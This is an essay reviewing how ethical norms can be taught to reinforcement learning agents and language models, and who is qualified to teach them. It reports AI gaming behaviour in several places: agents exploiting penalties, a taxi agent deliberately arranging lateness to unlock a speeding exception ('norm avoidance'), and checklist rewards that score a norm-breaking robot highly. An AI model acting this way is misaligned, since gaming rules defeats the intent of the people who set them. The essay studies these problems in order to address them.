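Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a sufficiently capable agent might discover these truths, much as a mathematician discovers theorems, and could then correct its teachers.

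But a reinforcement learning agent can know a moral truth without acting on it. The robot could be certain that squeezing past the child is wrong, just as it is certain that the corridor is shorter, and still squeeze past because its reward doesn't depend on whether an act is wrong. Realists can answer with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the argument that moral realism and internalism together would guarantee good goals in a machine far more intelligent than people.

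Internalism applies only to agents that make moral judgements of their own. The robot could predict what people would call wrong, or what a correct moral theory would forbid, and treat this as information about the world without making a moral judgement itself. Even if it did make such a judgement, the resulting motivation might be too weak to outweigh its other rewards.

An agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral, but many people may expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, of whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. It calls this inference an "apparent misconception".

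If a designer rewarded the agent for doing whatever is really right, the agent would have a reason to investigate, and the moral truth would be a hidden fact like those in the POMDP. But the agent would also need to know what counts as evidence for that truth. No camera can measure how likely the father is to object if squeezing past his child is truly wrong, so somebody has to decide whether human intuitions count as evidence and how far to trust them.

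Realists can accept all of this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat values as facts about what is good or bad, but they still have a designer write the ethical reward. Realism does change the teacher's role, because her judgements would then be evidence of a standard she didn't create, and they could be wrong.

### How much human input the argument requires

In all of these designs, people supply a normative starting point, whether a number, a theory, an assumption about mistakes or a rule about what counts as evidence. The argument from facts and values shows that the agent needs some input of this kind. A designer can meet that need by setting a penalty of −5 for squeezing past the child and never instructing the robot again, or by telling it to assume that people usually act on their values and then letting it watch them.

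The gap between facts and values doesn't show that teaching has to continue once the robot has a standard, or that more than one person has to supply that standard. The case for continued teaching depends on the further facts that the designer may have chosen the wrong penalty, the robot may find a way to exploit it, and the toddler will grow up. The case for consulting several people needs a moral premise, such as that the child's father is entitled to a say in how the robot treats his son.

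## In what form can teachers state norms?

Teachers have to put an agent's ethical standard into a form that the agent can use. A penalty for squeezing past a toddler applies to a single action, but the norm "if you break something, tell the owner before you leave" has a condition, a required action and a deadline. Suppose the woman lends her robot to a neighbour for the afternoon, and it breaks a mug while clearing his table. Whether the robot may leave depends on what it did earlier.

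### One norm in four forms

To demonstrate the norm, a teacher has to break something, find the neighbour, show him the pieces and apologise. A robot that watches her can learn details she might never think to write down, such as whether to interrupt a phone call. A demonstration is poorer evidence of what the norm forbids. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that people who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could notice. An observer can also mistake a shared preference for a norm. On a warm day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and many eat it, but only the queueing follows a norm.

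With comparisons, the teacher watches one recording in which the robot reports the broken mug and another in which it leaves silently, and she picks the first. She can also show how strong the norm is by choosing between a robot that reports the mug and is late and one that says nothing and is on time. But she may pick the report only because she likes the robot to speak before it leaves. And if the recordings start after the robot has swept up the pieces, she can't tell that there was anything to report.

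Temporal logic is a formal language for the order of events. In one common version, the norm becomes

G(break → (¬leave U tell))

Here G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Whenever the robot breaks something, it must not leave until it has told the owner. A program can check this formula against any record of events, but its verdict may differ from the teacher's:

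| What the robot does | Formula | Teacher's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the mug, tells the owner, leaves | Satisfied | Fine |
| Breaks the mug and a plate, mentions only the mug, leaves | Satisfied | Wrong |
| Breaks the mug, never leaves and never tells him | Violated | Unclear |
| Breaks the mug, flees a kitchen fire, phones him from outside | Violated | Fine |

The formula doesn't account for the plate because it treats "tell" as the same event whatever the robot reports. A more precise formula would track each object separately. The robot that never leaves violates the formula because U ("until") requires the telling to happen eventually. A weaker "until" drops that requirement, and the English sentence doesn't make clear which "until" the teacher meant.

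She could also leave the norm in English and let a language model apply it. The model would probably accept the phone call from outside the burning house, and it might classify a scratched table as broken, but not a biscuit. The teacher doesn't have to translate the norm, but the hard cases then depend on how the model interprets her sentence.

Teachers can mix these forms. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, trained an agent to cross a small grid without entering prohibited rooms. Simulated teachers either named the right action or scored the agent's last one. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more scoring tended to help the agent reach its goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% scoring. But the learned reward depended only on the colour of each square, so the agent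 could learn to avoid the red room but not to knock before entering it.

### Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Kasenberg explains in *AI Ethics* that inverse reinforcement learning seemed promising for ethics because nobody would have to write down every moral norm and social convention. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticize this idea in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, arguing that an inferred reward function can't represent norms that depend on what happened earlier.

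The difficulty arises because the reward R(s, a) depends only on the present state and action. A robot that has broken the mug and put the pieces in the bin may stand at the door in the same recorded state as a robot that has broken nothing. Leaving must then earn both robots the same reward.

Under this restriction, an agent can learn the opposite of the norm. Suppose the robot watches 200 visits. Visitors break something on 10 of them and tell the owner on 9 of those 10. On the other 191 visits, they leave without talking to the owner. If the state doesn't record the breakage, the robot sees only that visitors talk to the owner before leaving 4.5% of the time. Using the choice formula from the first section with a reliability parameter β of 1, it infers that talking to the owner is worth about 3.1 less than leaving directly, so it will leave without talking even after breaking something.

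One reply is to enlarge the state with a flag that switches on when the robot breaks something and off when it tells the owner. The 10 visits with a breakage then form a separate group. People talk to the owner in 9 of them, so the robot infers that talking is worth about 2.2 more than leaving. A designer who writes the reward by hand can penalise leaving while the flag is on. The same method works for any formula of this kind, because a small machine with a fixed number of internal states can track the history needed to evaluate the formula.

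However, each flag can double the number of states. Ten independent flags multiply it by up to 1,024, and a separate flag for each of 20 fragile objects multiplies it by about a million. The robot could instead store its entire history, but it would then rarely be in the same state twice and would have little to generalise from.

I think the reply refutes the claim that no reward function can represent such a norm. It gives less support to the idea that an agent could learn norms without anyone writing them down, because a designer who knows which flag to add has already written down most of the norm. Arnold and colleagues conclude that basic social coordination and moral reasoning require a hybrid system that represents norms explicitly, and adding the flag is a small step towards such a system.

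Arnold and colleagues also argue that ethical appraisal involves counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in other circumstances. If the robot confessed only because the neighbour walked in on it, people may want to know what it would have done if the neighbour hadn't. A longer memory wouldn't contain the answer, because that event never took place.

### Inferring a formula from behaviour

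An agent could search for the norm by generating candidate formulas and testing them against records of what people do. Counting how often each formula holds would mislead it. The mug formula holds on 199 of the 200 visits, but "if you break something, sing before you leave" holds on 190 of them even if nobody ever sang, because nothing broke on those visits. Only the 10 visits with a breakage are evidence for either formula.

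The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews methods for identifying norms. One of them, by Cranefield and colleagues, calculates the odds that a candidate norm exists versus there being no norm. For example, suppose people report a breakage 95% of the time if the norm exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Nine reports and one silence then multiply the odds in favour of the norm by about 2,290. If the agent started at 1,000 to 1 against because it was considering many formulas, it ends at about 2.3 to 1 in favour. But if friendly visitors would mention a breakage 80% of the time without any norm, the same observations multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

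The search is also hard in general. Alcaraz reports that Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding a single conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts a set of records is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The mug norm has this form. Alcaraz also criticises a method by Scheutz and Little, which uses inverse reinforcement learning to extract obligations from observed behaviour, because it can't distinguish norms from convenience. For example, people take the lift to the tenth floor because it is convenient, not because they are obliged to avoid the stairs.

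### Context, strength and updating

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it. The demand distinguishes norms from habits such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but don't demand of each other.

An agent has to recognise its context before it can pick out the relevant norms. When researchers asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. The agent also has to represent how strongly people demand compliance, since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". Malle and colleagues suggest giving each action in each context a number, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. The agent estimates this number from how consistently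 people comply, how forcefully they ask others to comply, and how severely they react to violations. The designer supplies a starting estimate of how many people comply, and the agent updates it by watching people and asking them.

Strength matters most when norms conflict. Suppose the neighbour is asleep, and waking people in the afternoon is rated 0.2. If reporting a broken vase is rated 0.9, the robot wakes him, because 0.9 is further than 0.2 from the neutral 0.5. If reporting a torn paper cup is rated 0.6, the robot lets him sleep, because 0.6 is closer to neutral than 0.2.

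They also describe a proposal that treats prevalence as uncertainty about this number, expressed as a confidence interval. This seems to confuse disagreement among people with a lack of data. An agent that has watched thousands of people may know precisely that 60% of them obey a norm, but a wide interval would make it look as if the agent had too little data.

### Penalties, filters and judges

Once a norm is in a form that a program can check, a designer has to decide how it should affect the agent. One option is to subtract a penalty for each violation, as in the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates a sufficient weight. Alcaraz advises against penalties for norms because, if the task reward has no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would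 raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would have no further effect.

A supervisor can instead remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In a design by Neufeld and colleagues, which Alcaraz describes, the agent then picks the most rewarding of the remaining legal actions. With the flag on, the robot at the door could not choose "leave".

Such a filter can fail if it checks only the next step. Suppose the neighbour goes out at six, and the robot has to leave at half past. At ten to six, the robot can legally clear one more plate, and then another, but once the neighbour has gone, it has nobody to tell and so no legal way to leave on time. The filter also gives the robot no experience of predicting violations, so the robot can't work out which illegal action would be least bad.

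Judging agents evaluate what the agent did after it has acted. In AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, each judge represents one moral value and has a graph of arguments for and against the agent's conduct, in which some arguments attack others. The judge keeps the arguments that apply, then works out which of them survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers. One possible score is

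arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

counting only survivors, with a score of ½ if there are none on either side. A judge for honesty might have "left without telling" as an argument against the robot. If the neighbour saw the mug fall, that fact could defeat the argument, and the robot would score ½ instead of 0. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the task reward. Alcaraz, who helped design it, now considers the method of combination largely arbitrary, and unsuitable for norms because the agent can trade an obligation against its task.

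### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, also uses judges, but they argue about different things and the agent uses their verdict differently. It takes its name from Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and draws on Jiminy, an earlier design for a moral adviser. Its main example is a self-driving taxi with two stakeholders, the taxi company and the law enforcement authority. A program called an avatar represents each stakeholder's arguments, since real people couldn't debate every manoeuvre.

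Suppose the taxi has stopped on the road beside a half-empty car park. The pipeline judges it as follows:

1. A program turns the raw state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "free parking within 40 metres".
2. Each avatar applies rules about what counts as what. At least ten free spaces within 40 metres count as "parking spot near".
3. The pipeline merges the avatars' arguments about each norm into one graph. The company argues that taxis are an exception to the ban on stopping, and the authority argues that nearby parking removes this exception.
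4. If the norm survives the argument and the taxi hasn't complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

The agent learns two separate estimates for each action, one of future task reward and one of future violations. When it acts, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi can expect a reward of 100 for stopping for a customer on the road and 80 for driving at 70 km/h, but each involves a violation. It can legally drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h, for a reward of 40, or at 50 km/h, for a reward of 60, so it drives at 50 km/h.

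Because the agent estimates future violations, it could learn to speak to the neighbour before six, which the one-step filter could not do. But the pipeline evaluates each state using only the facts in that state, so a designer would still have to add the flag for the mug.

Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. He compared the strict agent with a tolerant one that may accept slightly more expected violations in return for reward.

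| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic task | No violations; 77 points out of a possible 79 |
| No cost for waiting before the pick-up | No violations; the maximum of 140.5 points |
| Operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The agent complied |
| A short cut across the pavement | Only the tolerant agent took it, for more reward and one violation |

The agent missed two points in the basic task because one argument against stopping applied only until morning ended, and the agent couldn't tell exactly when that would be. These results show that the parts work together, but Alcaraz compared only two versions of his own agent, so they don't show whether the pipeline does better than penalties or filters. He also wrote the stakeholders' arguments himself, so the tests don't show whether real companies and authorities could write usable ones.

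### Exceptions that the agent creates for itself

In the test where waiting carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening instead of going straight to its passenger. In the evening, being late with a passenger on board could excuse speeding. The taxi broke no norm, but it had arranged to be late, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If the mug norm had an exception for sleeping owners, the robot could likewise tidy very slowly until the neighbour went to bed.

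His remedy is to make the agent track who caused the exception. The agent counts as responsible if some other available action would have made the exception less likely. It first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance under exceptions it caused, and only then maximises reward.

This rule alone can be too strict. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a household energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. An agent that takes less just to gain this permission is exploiting the norm, but one that takes less to share energy with its neighbours has a legitimate reason. A more elaborate version of the method allows exceptions that arise while the agent pursues another goal.

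Alcaraz tested the methods on six small, deterministic problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, an agent with the basic remedy in four, and an agent with the most elaborate version in all six. He had designed the problems around his own definition of norm avoidance, so solving all six shows only that the method implements that definition. The method also needs someone to label which goals are legitimate.

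### Exceptions, vague words and gaps

Even an exception that nobody deliberately created can mean two different things. If the neighbour is asleep, the duty to tell him about the mug may lapse, in which case the robot can leave and forget about it. Or the duty may remain but matter less than letting him sleep, in which case the robot ought to leave a note. A teacher who says "unless he's asleep" hasn't said which she means. Alcaraz's pipeline doesn't count a defeated norm as violated, and he doubts that computation can tell the two cases apart without more expert knowledge.

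Writing out all the exceptions is a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed ARIA, an algorithm that learns them from records of decisions. ARIA starts with a single argument for the decision and adds attacks between arguments, searching for the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions and choosing the smaller graph if two tie. Its accuracy averaged 91.5% on six standard datasets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis and wine. It reached 98.4% on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose who should survive a car accident. In one scenario, the learned graph supported saving two people who were crossing legally over five crossing illegally. ARIA had learned how a person decides, so the exceptions it learned are good only if that person's decisions are. It also needs someone to supply the norm itself.

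Vague words such as "near" raise a different problem, because somebody has to choose a number for them in any formula. In the taxi example, a car park counts as near up to 40 metres away, so a one-metre difference can decide whether stopping is a violation. A graded strength would soften the boundary, but somebody would still have to choose how quickly the strength falls with distance.

The norm also doesn't cover every case. If the robot loses the neighbour's key, it hasn't broken anything, so the formula allows it to leave without saying anything. A language model reading the English sentence may well extend the norm to the key, but it may equally extend it to something trivial, such as a used teabag.

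### Written principles as rewards

Language models made it practical to train on principles in ordinary English. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer using a principle from a written list, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, as in RLHF.

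The principle therefore reaches the agent as a large set of comparisons, so some of the information that comparisons lose is lost here too. If none of the pairs involves damage to someone's property, the reward model is not trained directly on applying the mug norm. The method does save human labour, because people write the list instead of judging each pair.

Later methods use the text of the norms more directly in training. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the wording of safety policies and trained them to reason about it before answering. A second model with access to the policies supplied the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a standard into a checklist. A language model marks each item, and the weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. In the mug example, a teacher might give 3 points for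 telling the owner, 2 for doing so before leaving, 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. A robot that slips out and sends an accurate, polite letter the next day would score 6 out of 8, even though the norm was about telling the owner before leaving. Like any weighted sum, a checklist lets points for some items make up for failing an essential one, unless the designer makes some items compulsory.

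Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explanation. It gives reasons for most of its norms and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible responses. Reasons should help where the norms have gaps, since a model that has learned why owners want to hear about a mug also has a reason to mention the key.

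A judge given the right principle may still apply it badly. In Ye and Benton's experiments, which didn't involve ethics, a reward model made much less use of an expert's feedback when the feedback was only included in its instructions than when the researchers fine-tuned the model. A teacher who writes a principle should therefore also check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

### Can the agent cite the norm it followed?

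A neighbour who asks why the robot told him about the mug might reasonably expect to hear the norm. An agent trained on penalties can't cite the norm, because it has only one combined estimate of reward. A filter makes this possible, because it can log which norm removed which action.

The trained taxi is somewhere in between. Alcaraz removes the avatars after training to protect the stakeholders' private information, which leaves the taxi with only its two estimates. In the basic version, the violation estimate adds all the norms together, so it can predict a violation but not identify which norm would be violated. A designer can instead keep a separate estimate for each norm. After an accident, investigators can also reconnect the avatars to see which norms applied in that state and which arguments defeated the others. They can then see how the pipeline would have evaluated the taxi's behaviour,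 which is good evidence about its training but doesn't establish why it acted as it did.

A language model can quote a principle but may have chosen its action for other reasons and found the principle afterwards. Engineers can test this by changing the facts the principle depends on. If a robot says it reported breaking a mug because the mug belonged to a neighbour, it should behave differently when it breaks a mug of its own.

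## Who is qualified to teach ethics to a machine?

Whichever form a norm takes, somebody has to decide what it requires. A person can have a claim to that job because the decision affects them or their child, or because they have relevant knowledge. The toddler's father has a right to be heard about how the robot passes his child, even if his judgement is poor. A nurse from a children's ward isn't the child's parent but may know better than he does what frightens a toddler.

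*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) reports the philosopher Julia Driver's distinction between people who are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, people who act well more often than others do, and people who have more insight into the nature of morality. Each form of teaching relies on a different ability. A demonstration needs somebody who behaves well, a comparison needs a good judge, and a written principle needs somebody who can explain what makes an act wrong. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, so a philosopher who writes excellent principles may be a poor person for the robot to copy.

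### Developers, users and the people affected

Developers know what the agent can do and how it might exploit a reward, and the public can hold them responsible for the result. In one system covered by *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, the researchers put ethical values into a judging agent, which then trained other agents in a simulated electricity grid. But developers are few, often resemble one another, work for an employer who wants to sell the product, and were not chosen to settle moral questions for everyone else.

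Users know their own circumstances, and an agent that serves them should know what they care about. The same review lists a system by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin that settles dilemmas by learning its users' preferences in each context. This works best when the user bears the consequences, but the woman on the sofa is at no risk when the robot squeezes past the toddler.

The people affected do bear that risk, and they often know things about it that nobody else does. But they may exaggerate it, and some, like the toddler, can't speak for themselves. Alcaraz's self-driving taxi, for example, has programs that produce arguments on behalf of the taxi company and the law enforcement authority, but none on behalf of pedestrians.

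### Samples of the public and professionals

Choosing teachers at random from the public avoids the suspicion that a developer picked people who agree with it. A random sample of 1,000 people also usually measures public opinion to within about three percentage points. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a language model on the resulting principles.

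A sample can accurately show what people think even when they are wrong. If most of a town approves of hitting children, a robot that learns from a perfect sample will learn to approve of it too. A random sample also contains few members of small groups. If 1% of the population used a wheelchair, about ten of the 1,000 people sampled would, but a question about blocked ramps would matter far more to them than to the other 990.

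Professionals have seen many cases and how they turned out. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* suggests that people who study moral reasoning may well reach better-supported conclusions than people who only think about simple issues. It also reports Autumn Fiester's objection that ethicists disagree extensively about what is permissible.

In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the model's. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), clinicians who rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, whereas random ratings would agree half the time. The clinicians' knowledge of suicide risk is a strong reason to consult them, but medical training doesn't settle how much a patient's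 privacy counts against her safety.

### Ethicists as teachers: GenEth

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems. Where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right, they think machines shouldn't be making the decision. GenEth is a program that learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but a designer could use its principle to rank an agent's options. It works as follows:

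1. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, such as whether a car should take control from its driver.
2. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, rates how far each action satisfies or violates the corresponding duties, and says which action is preferable.
3. The program subtracts the ratings of the worse action from those of the better one.
4. It then searches for the most general rule that fits every verdict.

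The ethicist prefers that the car take control when the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not when the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. From six cases like these, GenEth learned a principle with five alternative conditions. One condition amounts to a rule that the car should prevent speeding unless doing so could put somebody in serious danger.

GenEth also reports a contradiction when an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical ratings. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use a finer scale. A reward model trained on the same verdicts would treat the actions as equally good, and nobody would learn what the ethicist had left out.

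Anderson and Anderson tested the principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases that the program had learned from. Agreement on those cases shows that the outside ethicists mostly shared the verdicts of the ethicist who trained the program, but it is little evidence of how well the program handles new cases.

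Still, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, a decision Anderson and Anderson regard as less suitable for a machine. The result is encouraging for simple tasks, but we can't tell from 28 questions how often ethicists would agree about the situations a household robot meets.

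### How steady are expert and lay judgements?

Philosophers may be no better than other people at judging cases. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes a debate that began with psychological evidence that distorting influences affect ordinary people's moral intuitions. Defenders of philosophy reply that professional training makes philosophers' intuitions more reliable, much as training in physics does for physicists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it, though they were judging their own profession.

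In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of related scenarios in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. The order shouldn't matter to a person with a settled view, but it changed philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

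Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a framing test, in which two descriptions of the same policy differ only in whether they count the people saved or the people who die. Philosophers were no less affected by framing and order than other academics. Making them pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did self-reported expertise on the issue.

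These scenarios come from research on unstable judgement, so the results don't show that philosophers are generally no better at judging than other people. Philosophers also usually publish an argument only after months of criticism from colleagues, which a quick survey leaves out. But a comparison task for training an agent is much more like the survey. Developers who collect comparisons from philosophers should vary the order and wording of the questions, as they should for anyone else.

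In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide whether a self-driving car facing an unavoidable collision should keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and counted an answer as correct if it minimised pedestrian casualties. Separately, lay raters compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices.

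The agent trained with this human feedback answered 42.5% of the test scenarios correctly. When the researchers replaced the feedback with a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. According to Mbrice and colleagues, the raters had rewarded apparent heroism, preferring that the car sacrifice itself or do nothing rather than redirect the harm, even if more pedestrians died.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only two people rated the outcomes, both from a college population with no training in ethical theory, and the researchers say that the result may not hold for anyone else. The agent trained on their feedback never swerved left, although that was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for heroism would not obviously make an agent avoid the left but not the right. In a caption, the researchers say that the reward model overfit to noise in the raters' preferences,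 which would explain the pattern more simply.

The comparison also favours the agent that had no raters. It counted a choice as correct if it minimised casualties, so raters who sincerely rejected that standard could only lower the score. Asking the raters is a mistake if the designer has already decided that the car should minimise casualties, but a designer who still wants to know what the car should do can't use the score to show that the raters were wrong.

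### The credentials problem

Even if some people are better moral judges than others, a learner still has to find them. Cholbi describes experts in general as people whose word others ought to trust in their field, and adds that trust in a moral expert needs some justification. In a 2007 paper on what he called the credentials problem, he had argued that nobody who needs a moral expert can recognise one, because anyone who knows enough to check the advice doesn't need it.

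A robot that starts with no ethical standard can record that a nurse says "go round" and a salesman says "squeeze past", but it can't tell which of them is the expert.

People face a similar difficulty with doctors and mechanics, and they often manage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and describes five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
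- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past record

Goldman wasn't writing about moral experts, so it is worth checking how well each kind of evidence transfers.

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and another doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. Moral arguments are easier for outsiders to follow than arguments in physics because many of their premises are familiar, though a persuasive speaker can still defend a terrible conclusion.

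Two studies measured what readers thought of language models' moral advice, which may differ from how good the advice was. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes an earlier study in which 286 US adults compared answers by people and by GPT-4 on why certain acts were right or wrong. Readers in both studies may have responded to the advice's clarity or tone, or to its agreement with what they already believed. Their ratings don't show whether they could tell good advice from bad, so an agent trained on such ratings would learn to give advice that sounds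 wise, whether or not it is good.

**Agreement.** A second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence only if she might have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim in question, and X and Y two experts who both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

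Suppose experts X and Y are each right 80% of the time, whether or not H is true, and the learner starts at even odds. If X says H is true, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes H 80% likely. If Y judges independently and agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, and H becomes about 94% likely. If Y always repeats what X says, her agreement doesn't change the odds, and H stays at 80%. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right.

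Moral teachers are seldom independent of one another. Raters who work from the same instructions will agree partly because of those instructions, so a hundred raters may provide little more evidence than the person who wrote them. Members of a religious community or a philosophy department may also have learned their views from the same few people.

A degree shows that established members of a field approved of someone's work, which is helpful if the learner already has a reason to trust the field. A doctorate in ethics is good evidence that its holder knows the arguments about euthanasia, but much weaker evidence that she has reached the right conclusion.

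**Interests.** A teacher's interests are the easiest evidence to carry over to ethics, since a learner can often discover who pays a teacher without any moral knowledge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An ethicist paid by a company may be sincere and still judge its products less harshly. But in ethics an interest can also be a reason to listen. The father is biased about his son, but the robot should ask him because of his connection to the child.

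Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether she was right. Likewise, a customer who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car to start.

Outsiders seem to have no test for identifying an expert in ethics. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, uses the term "cognitive island" for a field in which only an expert can assess another expert. Outsiders can't test expertise in such a field directly, or indirectly through a connected field. Particle physics isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and outsiders can see that their reactors work. Nguyen considers morality one of the fields most likely to be an island, because an immoral person wouldn't recognise a good recommendation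 and no other field seems to depend on moral results.

### Ways out of the problem

A learner could judge a teacher by how people's lives go after they take the teacher's advice. If families who follow a nurse's advice have calmer children and fewer injuries, that seems to count in her favour, though other things in their lives may also have changed. This test can expose a teacher who keeps causing misery, but it assumes that misery is bad. It can also mislead when doing the right thing makes someone's life harder. For example, someone who follows good advice to report her employer's fraud may lose her job as a result.

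Few learners are complete novices in ethics. Cholbi himself thinks basic moral knowledge is widespread, since almost everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people. Designers can therefore test candidate teachers on easy cases and reject anyone who sees nothing wrong with frightening a toddler for fun. Candidates who pass may still be wrong about hard cases, but the test excludes some of the worst teachers. The robot can't set the test itself until someone has given it the right answers.

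Nguyen takes a similar middle position. He argues that expert advice can be useful on a cognitive island, because people with fairly good judgement can use one another's help. In a 2018 chapter, Cholbi denies that experts need to trust each other in this way. He argues that a lawyer who hires another lawyer for her own case is too close to the matter to count as an expert on it. The two philosophers seem to differ mainly about whether to call her an expert. On either account, the woman waiting for her glasses has a reason to let someone else judge how close the robot may come to the child, however good her judgement usually is.

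Nguyen worries about learners who start out badly. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who shares his racism, and the advice will make him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. An agent that chose its own teachers would run the same risk. If its first reward function gave too little weight to the child's fear, the salesman would look like the better judge. His lessons would lower that weight further, which would make him look better still. Designers therefore have a reason to choose the first teachers themselves, and to keep some whom the agent can't dismiss.

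### Accepting a moral claim on someone's word

Even if a learner could identify a moral expert, some philosophers think there is something wrong with simply accepting her conclusions. In Nguyen's example, it seems fine to believe that a car needs a new belt because the mechanic said so, but odd to believe that euthanasia is wrong only because somebody else said so. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called such moral deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

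One explanation for why deferring to moral experts seems wrong is the credentials problem, since it is unwise to rely on an expert one can't identify. Another is that people ought to make up their own minds about right and wrong. A person who refrains from cruelty only because a friend told her to seems to be missing something, even if the friend is right.

The second explanation has less force for a robot, whose owner wants it to keep clear of the child and may not care whether it understands why. Deference also seems better than the alternatives while the robot has no moral judgement of its own. But the worry still applies when people take moral advice from a machine. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, and does whatever it recommends, is deferring to its teachers without knowing who they are. She can judge the advice for herself if the chatbot gives its reasons, which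 a robot in a corridor has no time to do.

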